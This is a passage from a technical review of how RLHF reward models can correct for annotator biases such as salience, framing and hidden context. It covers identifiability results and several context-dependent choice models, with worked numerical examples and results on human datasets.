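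Whether that is acceptable depends on what annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, one of which covers two kinds of evidence. Each implies a different target for a correction:

| Role of the annotators | What a correction should recover |
|---|---|
| Extension: they apply the designers' judgment to new cases | The choice the designers would have made |
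| Evidence about facts | The true answer, such as which reply contains an error |
| Evidence about a community | The views that people in the community hold |
| Authority: they decide on the public's behalf | The annotators' own decision, reached by a fair procedure |

Extension avoids most of the welfare dispute, because the annotators' own preferences aren't the target. With authority, changing the choices afterwards would overrule the people who were supposed to decide, so the developer should improve the conditions before they choose. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For A and B, annotators with relevant expertise could give evidence about accuracy, and a representative panel could decide how much presentation should count.

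### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A developer with a clear target still has to infer it from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't allow this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains everything the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour,

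π = p(R).

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, which proves the theorem. Collecting more observations can't identify the person's true reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well. For an annotator, they would be:

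- The annotator values nothing and clicks out of habit.
- The annotator values exactly the clicks he or she makes, and never errs.
- The annotator hates exactly those clicks, and always does the worst thing possible.

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of the clicks, which any correct explanation must also generate. A psychologically reasonable explanation must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer but do not prove it, and the length of an explanation written as a program also depends on the programming language.

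A related result holds without any conjecture about the complexity of human biases. Reversing both the values and the planner in any reasonable explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and also pursues it backwards, leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. A simple version of this problem occurs in the Bradley–Terry model, where A gets 55% of the choices whether the utility gap is 0.2 with β = 1 or −0.2 with β = −1. Developers sensibly assume that β is positive, meaning that people tend to pick what they prefer, but no number of comparisons could establish this.

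Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that most errors come from a reasonable use of limited time, attention and memory, which could narrow the possibilities. Under this assumption, it is implausible that a person consistently pursues the worst outcome, and choices made after longer thought deserve more weight. The assumption fits an annotator who missed a factual error through haste better than one who simply likes headings.

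The theorem also explains why collecting more votes could not establish how much formatting should count in chatbot rankings. The votes depend only on the total weight voters gave to formatting, so they cannot be used to determine how much of that weight came from distraction.

### Separating salience from a taste for presentation

An experiment can sometimes separate such explanations if the developer makes an assumption about how context affects choices. Suppose A gets 42% of the choices. The annotators' considered weights may be 0.8 and 0.2, distorted by salience, or they may really want weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The developer then has a random half of the annotators read the badly wrong answer from the earlier example, which scores 1 for accuracy and 6.5 for presentation, before they compare A and B. In that group, A's share should rise to 64% if salience is distorting the choices and stay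 at 42% otherwise. With 100 annotators in each group, a gap of 22 percentage points would be about three times its standard error.

The two shares are also enough to calculate the correction. Let a be the weight on accuracy that enters the choice. A is one point ahead on accuracy and three behind on presentation, so the utility gap is

a − 3(1 − a) = 4a − 3.

With β = 1, a share of 42% implies a = 2/3, which makes the weight on accuracy twice the weight on presentation. A share of 64% implies a = 8/9, which makes it eight times as large. Let r be the considered ratio. Salience theory multiplies r by δ when presentation stands out and divides it by δ when accuracy does:

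r × δ = 2 and r / δ = 8.

Multiplying the equations gives r² = 16, so r = 4 and the considered weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the equations gives δ = 0.5. A's corrected share is 55%.

For this to work, the developer must know the attribute scores and β, although in this example a wrong β changes the result only slightly. With β = 2, the same shares imply a weight of 0.77 on accuracy and a corrected share of 54%. Annotators in the first group must also not already have a similar bad answer in mind, and those in the second must remember the one they saw.

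The correction also assumes that the bad answer changes only what stands out to the annotator. But an annotator who sees it may reasonably conclude that the chatbot is unreliable and that accuracy deserves more weight. In that case, 64% could be the annotator's considered view, and lowering it to 55% would add an error.

Finally, the theory has to be right. Focusing, in which people give more weight to attributes with a wider range, also predicts a rise. The table uses the same illustrative functions as before and chooses the considered weights so that every explanation fits the original 42%:

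| Explanation | Considered accuracy weight | A's share, A and B only | After an answer with accuracy 1 | After answers with accuracy 3 and 10 | Undistorted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.67 | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Salience, δ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 42% | 64% | 42% | 55% |
| Focusing | 0.70 | 42% | 60% | 61% | 45% |

A developer who saw A's share rise to between 60% and 64% could rule out the first explanation but couldn't easily separate the other two, which differ on which answer is better. A third group whose members first see the two answers with accuracy scores of 3 and 10 would help, because only focusing predicts a rise in that group.

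### Choices that survive a change of frame

A frame is a feature of presentation that affects choices but not what people value, such as whether a pension plan enrols workers automatically. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) gives conditions under which choices in different frames reveal, exactly or within limits, the preferences of people who choose consistently across the frames. The analyst does not need a detailed theory of attention.

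Treat the remembered bad answer as a frame. Suppose each annotator has a fixed choice in each frame, and the bad answer never moves anyone from A to B. Then the two shares divide the annotators into three groups:

| Choice without the bad answer | Choice with it | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 42% |
| B | A | 22% |
| B | B | 36% |

If people who make the same choice in both frames reveal what they prefer, 42 of the 78 consistent annotators (54%) prefer A. This calculation doesn't require attribute scores, β or δ.

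The preferences of the other 22% are unknown, so the share of all annotators who favour A could be anywhere from 42% to 64%. It is 54% if their preferences resemble everyone else's, but people who are easily swayed may differ in other ways. Goldin and Reck explain that an analyst needs to know how preferences relate to sensitivity to the frame before drawing conclusions about everyone. They develop tools for studying this relationship and illustrate them with pension enrolment data.

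An annotator's choices can be the same in both frames and still be wrong. If response B's headings distract the annotator in both, the method will treat the effect of that distraction as a preference.

### Irrational choices as evidence

Biases can make a person's values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with known values and known biases, then measured how well an algorithm could recover the values from behaviour. They used simulations because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly. They tested eight kinds of irrationality at different strengths in small random environments. When the algorithm knew the bias, seven of the eight had at least one setting that revealed more about the person's values than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory's value function.

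A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic in much the same way however much they value speed. A short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if they value speed enough, and otherwise merges normally. Given four possible sets of values, the algorithm resolved about half of its uncertainty by watching the short-sighted driver and almost none by watching the one who plans ahead.

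Noise in an annotator's choices can help us estimate how much better one answer is than another. An annotator who always picked the better answer would choose A every time, whether its utility was higher than B's by 0.2 or 2. A Bradley–Terry annotator with β = 1 would pick A 55% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

These gains require the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues' algorithm treated biased people as noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to beat the noise model. An inexact estimate also helps in the example of A and B. Correcting the 42% share with δ = 0.7 gives 49%, and with δ = 0.3 it gives 62%. Both are closer to the true 55% than the uncorrected share, although 49% still puts B ahead.

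### Small errors in the model

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so it matters how much the model's errors distort the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that, when actions vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model's predictions while the squared error in the inferred values exceeds half the largest possible. The proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset.

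The encouraging result covers better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

The model's error is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. This means, roughly, that once an option starts to become less attractive as one of the person's values grows stronger, it can't become more attractive again as that value grows further. A larger c makes the bound tighter.

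Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, then tried models of human behaviour that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the researchers could infer where the players were trying to land.

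This bound leaves two gaps for reward modelling. It assumes that a single set of values fits the data best, which excludes the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. It also limits the error in the estimated values, but not in the ranking of close options. In the example, ignoring salience lowers the estimated weight on accuracy only from 0.80 to 0.67, but that is enough to rank B above A.

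### Options the person never considered

A model can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses the running example of a shop that sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy pack with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

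Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors with people demonstrating routes across a grid containing lava. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of one based on the right set of options. In every type of error they tested, the median regret was zero, but the averages differed greatly:

| Did the person consider the best option? | Did the robot's assumed set include everything the person considered? | Average regret |
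|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.001 |
| No | Yes | 0.228 |
| No | No | 2.059 |

In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted, for example that the person was trying to touch as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues also prove that regret averages zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two possible mix-ups are equally likely. In their experiments, assuming too many options tended to do less harm than leaving some out.

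An ordinary pairwise comparison has a known choice set, as long as the annotator reads both answers. Rankings are riskier because if an annotator sees nine answers but reads only four carefully, the data may show an excellent answer losing when the annotator never properly considered it. The evoked set creates a different problem, because a remembered answer can influence the choice even though the annotator cannot pick it.

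### Context missing from the data

Most preference datasets don't record the evoked set. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the instructions and passing influences on judgment. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers across all hidden contexts.

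This can differ from ranking by average utility. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

With hidden context effects, the reward model's ranking of A and B can depend on how the developer scheduled the comparisons. If a fifth of the comparisons follow the badly wrong answer, A gets 46% of all choices and the reward model scores B higher. If half of them do, A gets 53% and scores higher than B.

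Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, except for some unusual noise distributions. Salience breaks this condition because it favours particular answers, such as those with eye-catching layouts. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

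Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data affects the choices. The researchers tested it on the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

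A developer can also use the ranges cautiously by giving each answer a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 13% for the most cautious version of the new method.

But a wide range for answer B could mean either that annotators disagree about headings or that each annotator's view changes with context. Repeating comparisons in different contexts would help show which explanation is right.

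## Choice models that correct for context, fitted to human data

Few datasets repeat a comparison in different contexts, so several researchers have tried to correct for context with a formula for how the displayed options might change a choice. They fit the formula to thousands of recorded choices, then keep the estimated utilities and discard the estimated context effects. This works only if the formula is roughly right and the data make it possible to separate utilities from context effects.

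### Comparing only what differs most

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people comparing two items use only the few attributes on which the items differ most. The analyst knows each item's score on every attribute, x, and wants to learn the weights, w. The chance that item i beats item j is

P(i over j) = σ(Σ wₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)),

where the sum covers only the t attributes with the largest differences. If t equals the total number of attributes, this is the Bradley–Terry model with utility as a weighted sum. The true ranking, which the analyst wants to recover, uses every attribute. This is a blunt version of salience theory, since an attribute counts either fully or not at all.

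Suppose answer A scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for presentation, answer B scores 6 and 8, and the considered weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With t = 1, annotators notice only the three-point difference in presentation, so the gap is 0.2 × (5 − 8) = −0.6 and they choose A 35% of the time. If A is instead compared with answer E, which scores 4 and 6, accuracy differs most, so the gap is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and they choose A 92% of the time. An analyst who knows the rule can calculate the weight on presentation from the first pair and the weight on accuracy from the second. Applying both weights to A and B gives A its correct share of 55%.

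The analyst picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). The model is a logistic regression on attribute differences, with the ignored differences set to zero, so ordinary software can find the best solution.

Each pair gives a list of attribute differences, again with zeros for the ignored ones. Bower and Balzano also prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when these lists span the whole space of attributes, which means that any change in the weights would alter at least one predicted win rate. The pairs above give (0, −3) and (3, 0), which span both attributes. If presentation differed most in every pair, even unlimited data would not reveal the weight on accuracy.

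Pairs alone can therefore identify the weights only if the analyst already knows which attributes people used. In the example, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with weights of 0.975 and 0.525 predicts the same 35% and 92%, and it ranks B above A. Telling the two models apart requires another pair. If answer F is as accurate as A but scores 7 for presentation, the salient-feature model predicts that people will choose A over F 40% of the time, while the ordinary model predicts 26%.

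### Districts and shoes

Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgments of electoral districts. American law calls for compact districts but does not define compactness precisely. Aaron Kaufman, Gary King and Mayya Komisarchik had shown people pairs of districts and asked which was more compact. They suspected that people used different features for different pairs.

In one set of three districts, the first beat the second 100% of the time, the second beat the third 67% of the time, and the first beat the third 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be 100%, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce these rates. Of 48 such triples, 17 violated strong transitivity, three violated the moderate condition and none violated the weak one. Each pair had about 55 judgments on average, so a typical win rate has a sampling error of about six points.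 Chance may therefore explain some of the 17 violations, but it is unlikely to explain the 30-point shortfall in the first example.

The researchers fitted the model to 5,150 comparisons, with 27 measured features per district, and used the weights to rank districts that were not in the training data. They compared these rankings with people's rankings of whole sets of districts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other.

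| People who made the rankings | Salient features | Bradley–Terry, same features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 students, consultants, legislators and judges | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 103 online workers | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Undergraduates, set 1 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Undergraduates, set 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Undergraduates, set 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Undergraduates, set 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
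| Undergraduates, set 5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The salient-feature model beat Bradley–Terry on six of the seven sets. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the same four undergraduates produced the data in the last five rows, and the gains in the two large groups were small.

Pairwise comparisons and rankings can also conflict. In four of the 20 pairs of districts that appeared in both kinds of data, the district that usually won the direct comparison usually ranked lower in the full rankings. The salient-feature model treats the rankings as the truth, but people sorting 20 districts may also take shortcuts. Agreement with the rankings therefore only shows that the model matches another format, which could have its own distortions.

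In the second test, people saw photographs of two shoes and said which was more open, pointy, sporty or comfortable. The model used nearly a thousand features that software had extracted from the images. It predicted the majority choice for 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the question, and its accuracy was always within two percentage points of Bradley–Terry's. It did better on one of eight tests and worse on four.

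One possible reason is that the question already specified which quality to judge, so salience had less influence on people's choices. The data also contained no rankings and no complete triples, so Bower and Balzano could not test transitivity or check whether the model recovered a truer ordering, as it had with districts.

### A separate effect for every pair of options

The other approach is to let the data reveal the context effects. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, give every option a separate influence on every other. If C is the set of options on display, the probability of choosing x is

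P(x from C) = exp(Σ u(x,z)) / Σ exp(Σ u(y,z)).

Each inner sum covers the other options z in the set, and the outer sum in the denominator covers all the options y. The term u(x,z) is the amount z adds to or subtracts from x's total. It equals z's contextual effect on x minus z's own utility, so an option's own utility enters the formula by lowering the totals of its rivals. Seshadri and colleagues call this the context-dependent random utility model, which needs no attribute scores.

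When only A and B are shown, the log-odds of choosing A are u(A,B) − u(B,A). If A is chosen 55% of the time, this difference is 0.2, but the two numbers could be 0.2 and 0, or 5.2 and 5. For ten answers, the model has 89 free parameters, but there are only 45 pairwise win rates. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the parameters are never identifiable from choice sets of a single size. Pairwise comparisons alone can therefore show how often each answer beats another, but not how much of that is due to context.

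Adding a third answer, C, changes this. A's log-odds against B become

u(A,B) + u(A,C) − u(B,A) − u(B,C).

Subtracting the log-odds of A over B in the plain pair from their log-odds when C is also shown gives u(A,C) − u(B,C), C's effect on the choice between A and B. If A's share against B rises from 42% to 64% when a badly wrong answer is shown with them, this effect is about 0.9. The researchers prove that the whole model is identifiable if there are at least four options and people choose from every pair and every triple.

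To separate an option's own utility from context, the researchers require each option's effects on the others to add up to zero. This mathematical convention makes the answer unique, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting utility is the one a person would endorse on reflection.

In two surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work and to the shops, the model predicted held-out choices better than standard models did, and a statistical test firmly rejected Luce's choice axiom. Seshadri and colleagues also fitted it to 3,355 choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. They added a penalty that selects the smallest parameters that fit, because all the sets were the same size. The penalty doesn't harm the predictions, but it partly determines the estimated effects.

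The model is also hard to apply to AI outputs because it learns separate parameters for each option, and nearly every chatbot answer is new.

### Weights that depend on the average option

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, avoid this drawback by working with attributes. In their linear context logit, the weights change with the average attribute scores of the displayed options:

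weights in set C = θ + M·x̄,

where θ contains the base weights, x̄ the average scores and M a table of context effects. One entry of M might mean that higher average prices make diners care more about the wine list, and another that they make diners care less about fast service. The adjusted weights then go into the usual choice formula. With d attributes, the model has d² + d parameters.

Tomlinson and Benson also give a span condition, which roughly requires that the choice sets have sufficiently different averages and contain sufficiently different options. Pairs can satisfy it, so pairs alone can identify θ and M if the model is correct. But some context effects in this model lead to exactly the same predictions about pairs as a utility that ignores context.

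Suppose the weight on accuracy is always 0.8 and the weight on presentation is 0.85 minus a tenth of the average presentation score. For A and B the average is 6.5, so the weight is 0.2 and A gets 55% of the choices. Now suppose instead that context has no effect but presentation has diminishing returns, so that a score of p is worth 0.85p − 0.05p². Presentation is then worth 3.0 for A and 3.6 for B, which puts B ahead by 0.6 on presentation, the same as before. The two explanations agree for every possible pair, because

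(0.85 − 0.1 × (p + q)/2) × (p − q) = (0.85p − 0.05p²) − (0.85q − 0.05q²).

The context explanation and diminishing returns predict different results once a third answer is added. If that answer scores 2 for presentation, the average falls to 5 and the weight rises to 0.35. A's share against B then falls to 44% under the context explanation but stays at 55% under diminishing returns.

The same algebra applies to any effect that is equal in both directions, such as when accuracy raises the weight on presentation as much as presentation raises the weight on accuracy. From pairs, we can identify only the remaining part of M, in which the two effects are equal in size and opposite in sign. That part can make preferences cyclic, so no context-free utility can reproduce it.

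The meaning of θ also depends on where the analyst puts zero, because θ gives the weights for a set whose average scores are all zero. In the example, the base weight on presentation is 0.85 on the original scale, which puts B far ahead of A. If the analyst subtracts 6.5 from every presentation score, the base weight becomes 0.2 and A leads. Both versions predict the same choices, so the analyst has to decide which context should count as neutral before calling either one the stable utility.

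Tomlinson and Benson mostly use the model to look for patterns. In one hotel dataset, users who saw more hotels on sale seemed more willing to pay, a correlation that the researchers say needs an experiment. Chatbot preference data would raise the same problem, because a request for a formal report both produces answers with many headings and makes headings more useful. Unless the analyst accounts for the prompt, the stronger preference for headings will look like a context effect.

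### Noisy estimates and attribute comparisons

De Peuter and colleagues started from a psychological theory that Andrew Howes and colleagues published in 2016. In this theory, people have stable utilities but can't observe them exactly, so they combine a noisy estimate of each option's utility with simple comparisons between options, such as "this one is cheaper" or "these are about equally good". A tolerance for each attribute determines what counts as equal, and with probability ε a comparison is a random guess. People then use this evidence to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

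Context effects arise because comparisons carry information. Suppose a shopper is unsure how good a beer with a rating of 50 is. If a decoy beer costs the same but has a lower rating, the shopper has a reason to think better of the first beer. The decoy helps a more expensive beer with a rating of 70 less, because that beer has a higher rating than the decoy but also costs more. Adding the decoy therefore raises the first beer's share, although shoppers' values haven't changed. Howes and colleagues argued that such preference reversals can be the best response to uncertainty.

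In this theory, context can affect choices even between two options. Comparing A and B shows only that A is more accurate and B is better presented, not by how much. If answers usually vary about equally on both attributes, this favours A, because accuracy matters four times as much as presentation. The noisier the annotator's direct estimate, the more the comparison counts, and the further A's share of choices rises above what direct estimates alone would give. Salience theory predicts a shift toward B for the same pair.

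Inferring someone's weights from their choices requires averaging over every estimate and comparison the person might have had in mind, which is not feasible to calculate exactly. De Peuter and colleagues approximated this calculation with two neural networks. They simulated many sets of options, weights and noisy observations, and trained the first network to predict the expected utilities a person would calculate. They trained the second to predict the resulting choice probabilities directly from the options, weights and noise settings. Because the second network is differentiable, they could adjust the weights and noise settings step by step to fit real choices.

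They called the result CRCS, for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate. In a test with gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the slower, original method in 92% of cases. They also built a combined model, LC-CRCS, in which the weights shift with the average option, as in the linear context logit, before they enter the network.

### Fit on four datasets

De Peuter and colleagues compared five models on four sets of human choices:

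- Hotels: one of three hotels, described by price and review rating.
- Districts: the more compact of two districts, from the study by Kaufman and colleagues, with six geometric measures.
- Cars: one of six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars, with 21 features.
- Properties: the top-ranked of three properties in the experiment by Dumbalska and colleagues, fitted separately for each participant.

The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood on choices held out from fitting. The value is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the choices people made.

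| Model | Hotels | Districts | Cars | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 573 | 3,432 | 7,414 | 103,669 |
| Salient features | 573 | 3,432 | 7,416 | 103,711 |
| Linear context logit | 553 | 3,305 | 7,290 | 100,683 |
| CRCS | 536 | 3,371 | 7,322 | 100,450 |
| LC-CRCS | 536 | 3,276 | 7,345 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS did best or tied for best on three datasets, and the linear context logit did best on cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that CRCS had too few sets of cars to train on. They could generate as many new sets as they liked for hotels and districts, but not for cars, because the car descriptions depended on details of each participant, such as income.

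The improvements are statistically significant but modest. For districts, the typical probability given to the actual choice rose from 52.8% with Bradley–Terry to 54.3% with LC-CRCS, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the district data consist only of pairs, the linear context logit's advantage there might come from curved utility. The Bradley–Terry model tested was linear. Adding squares and products of the six measures to it would make the comparison fairer, since it could then match much of what the linear context logit can do with pairs, even though it has no context effect.

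CRCS has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. The researchers used the property data to simulate an interview in which each model selected the most informative questions for a participant. Over 25 questions and 75 participants, both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining choices better than the other models at every step after the start. CRCS starts with a theory of context effects, so it doesn't have to learn them from scratch as the linear context logit does.

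### Why the salient-feature model lost its advantage

The salient-feature model scores the same as Bradley–Terry for districts in De Peuter's table, whereas Bower and Balzano found that it did better with the same kind of data. A difference in what the two teams measured explains most of the apparent conflict. Bower and Balzano's gains for districts were in reproducing rankings, while De Peuter's table shows how well the models predict choices. When Bower and Balzano tested predictions of new choices, with shoes, they found no gain either. When De Peuter and colleagues compared the models with rankings, the salient-feature model did slightly better than Bradley–Terry, with a tau of 0.22 against 0.16.

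The remaining difference in size has several possible causes. Bower and Balzano had 27 features, while De Peuter and colleagues had only six, all established measures of compactness, so ignoring most of the six would discard useful information. Bower and Balzano also set t to 2 because that value best reproduced a separate set of rankings by 13 people, but the best t for rankings need not be the best for predicting choices. If the best t for choices is close to the full number of attributes, the model approaches Bradley–Terry, and the two should score nearly the same. Bower and Balzano's simulations show that the wrong t can greatly increase the error in the weights.

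Their Bradley–Terry baseline may also have been weak. They chose its settings using the same 13 rankings, which led to a very strong penalty on large weights. The resulting model predicted the majority choice for only 56% of its own training pairs, compared with 69% for the salient-feature model.

### Better prediction, worse recovery

A model can predict choices better and still get people's utilities wrong. To check for this, De Peuter and colleagues used each model's weights, without its context effects, to rank six sets of districts. They then compared these rankings with ones made by small groups of people.

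| Model | Kendall's tau, no restrictions | Kendall's tau, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | – |
| Salient features | 0.22 | – |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.29 |
| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.53 |

In the first column, the three models that predicted choices best produced rankings that tended to run opposite to people's own. The simple Bradley–Terry model matched people's rankings better than any of the three. A developer who chose a model by how well it predicted choices would have picked one of the worst for recovering utility.

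The researchers think that participants had somewhat different ideas of compactness. A model with one set of weights for everyone can't represent this disagreement directly, so a flexible model may fit it as a context effect. Hidden context causes the same ambiguity in reward models. The linear context logit's context effects may also have partly stood in for curved utility, in which case removing them would remove part of what people valued.

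The restrictions in the second column limit how much each model can attribute to context or noise. With them, CRCS and LC-CRCS recovered the rankings far better than the other models, which is the best evidence so far that modelling context can improve estimates of utility. But the researchers tuned the restrictions on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the reported averages. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because even if CRCS had matched that ranking perfectly, its average on the other five would be 0.55.

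The restrictions are more concerning. For CRCS, the researchers kept errors in the attribute comparisons near zero and fixed the noise in the utility estimates at about 25. With standardized measures and weights scaled to a length of one, utilities usually differ by only a few units, much less than the noise. The fitted person therefore judges almost entirely by how the districts rank on each measure. The noise settings listed for training the network also make values above about 6 very rare, so the network may have been extrapolating at 25.

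The reported significance is doubtful too. A Wilcoxon test on six pairs of values can't produce a p-value below 0.016, so the reported p < 0.001 presumably comes from treating the 25 repeated fits of each model as independent observations.

The property data would allow a more direct test. Participants were supposed to rank properties by their own valuation minus the rent, so the correct weights on valuation and rent, both measured in money, are equal and opposite. An analyst could check how close each model's weights come to these values, but De Peuter and colleagues used the data to test how well the models predict choices. They tested whether preferences could be recovered in simulated design tasks, such as choosing the front structure of a car, where CRCS led to good recommendations after about ten questions. CRCS also generated the simulated designers' choices in those tasks, so the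 tests show that the procedure works when the theory is true.

### Learned decision rules

People may also simplify the attributes before comparing anything. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, learn such simplifications from pairwise comparisons. Their model first passes each attribute through a learned rule h, then adds up the results and compares the totals:

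P(x over y) = σ(Σ hₖ(xₖ) − Σ hₖ(yₖ)).

The model was fitted separately to each person's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney, with 15 people in one study and 40 in another. For one participant, the step from no dependents to one mattered much more than the step from one to two. Expected years of life gained mattered to this person only when the patient had no dependents.

The model's average accuracy was 90% in both studies, compared with 90% and 89% for ordinary logistic regression. The gain was larger for simulated people who followed known rules (89% against 85%). In one simulated case, the model correctly identified a rule that gave extra credit to patients who had waited more than six years. The simulations test whether the model can recover a known rule, but they cover only rules of the kind it can express.

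Cousins and colleagues use "context" to mean the other attributes of the same option, such as the patient's dependents in the example above. Each patient has a single score that doesn't depend on the other patient. The model therefore can't produce the win rates of 100%, 67% and 70% from the district study, or any other context effect in the sense used here.

Its value for correction is that someone could inspect a learned rule and, as Cousins and colleagues suggest, replace it if it reflects fatigue or bias. For example, an annotator might see that any answer with at least three headings got a bonus, reject that rule, and ask for headings to count only in long answers. The annotator would then be making the normative judgment that the other models leave to a formula. The researchers say their claims about interpretability still need testing with real users.

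*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) describes flexible alternatives to Bradley–Terry for people who can't distinguish options of similar utility or who have several conflicting utilities. It also covers models that directly predict which of two options wins. Such a model can represent circular preferences, but it need not assign each option a single utility, so a developer would have to decide how to turn its predictions into scores.

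### What free text would require

All the models that estimate attribute weights need a score for each option on each attribute. A reward model processes text through a neural network and isn't given separate scores for accuracy or presentation. De Peuter and colleagues say that CRCS could be applied to chatbot answers once someone has converted them into features, but that this would leave out how people read and interpret the answers. They consider adding those processes a promising next step.

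The attributes have to correspond to things that people notice. The network's internal numbers would not be enough, because an analyst can rotate them, mixing each with the others, and adjust the weights so that every utility stays the same. The rotation changes which numbers differ most between two answers, so a rule based on the t most different attributes would give different results for the same data.

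*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an automated method for finding a small number of dimensions, each with a plain-language label, in a collection of choice problems. In experiments on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449, these dimensions helped predict preferences significantly better than random ones did. Feedback in ordinary language also consistently made participants more likely to endorse what the model had learned about them. Correcting for salience also requires accurate scores on each dimension.

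Errors in those scores can be mistaken for salience effects. Software can count headings almost perfectly, but accuracy scores depend on fact-checking and will contain mistakes. Suppose a third of the variation in the accuracy scores is random error and the two attributes are unrelated. A regression will then estimate the weight on accuracy at roughly 0.53 instead of 0.8, while the weight on presentation stays near 0.2. With these weights, B scores higher than A even though the annotators made no mistake. The people or models that score accuracy must also work separately from the annotators whose choices the analyst wants to correct, because an overall impression of an answer can influence both the score and the choice.

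The linear context logit also needs more parameters as the number of attributes grows, from six for two attributes to 420 for twenty. CRCS needs realistic sets of possible answers for training, and each trained network handles only one set size. Developers would also have to record every answer shown on the screen, because splitting a ranking of nine answers into 36 pairs discards the variation in context that these models need.

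None of these models includes answers the annotator remembers. The linear context logit could include them if the analyst replaced the average of the displayed answers with the average of those the annotator had recently judged. If the developer assigned those earlier answers at random, the same pair would appear after different histories. This would also solve the problem with pairs, because diminishing returns can't make the choice between A and B depend on earlier answers.

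## Reward-model training tests with biased comparisons

The choice models fitted to hotels and districts need a score for every attribute, and chatbot answers don't have these scores. Researchers who train reward models on text have therefore tried cruder corrections, which reweight comparisons, add new ones or change the loss. Almost none of these corrections target context effects, and most target reasoning errors, careless annotators or a preference for long answers. Their results still suggest how well a correction for context would work.

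### An AI judge that sets β

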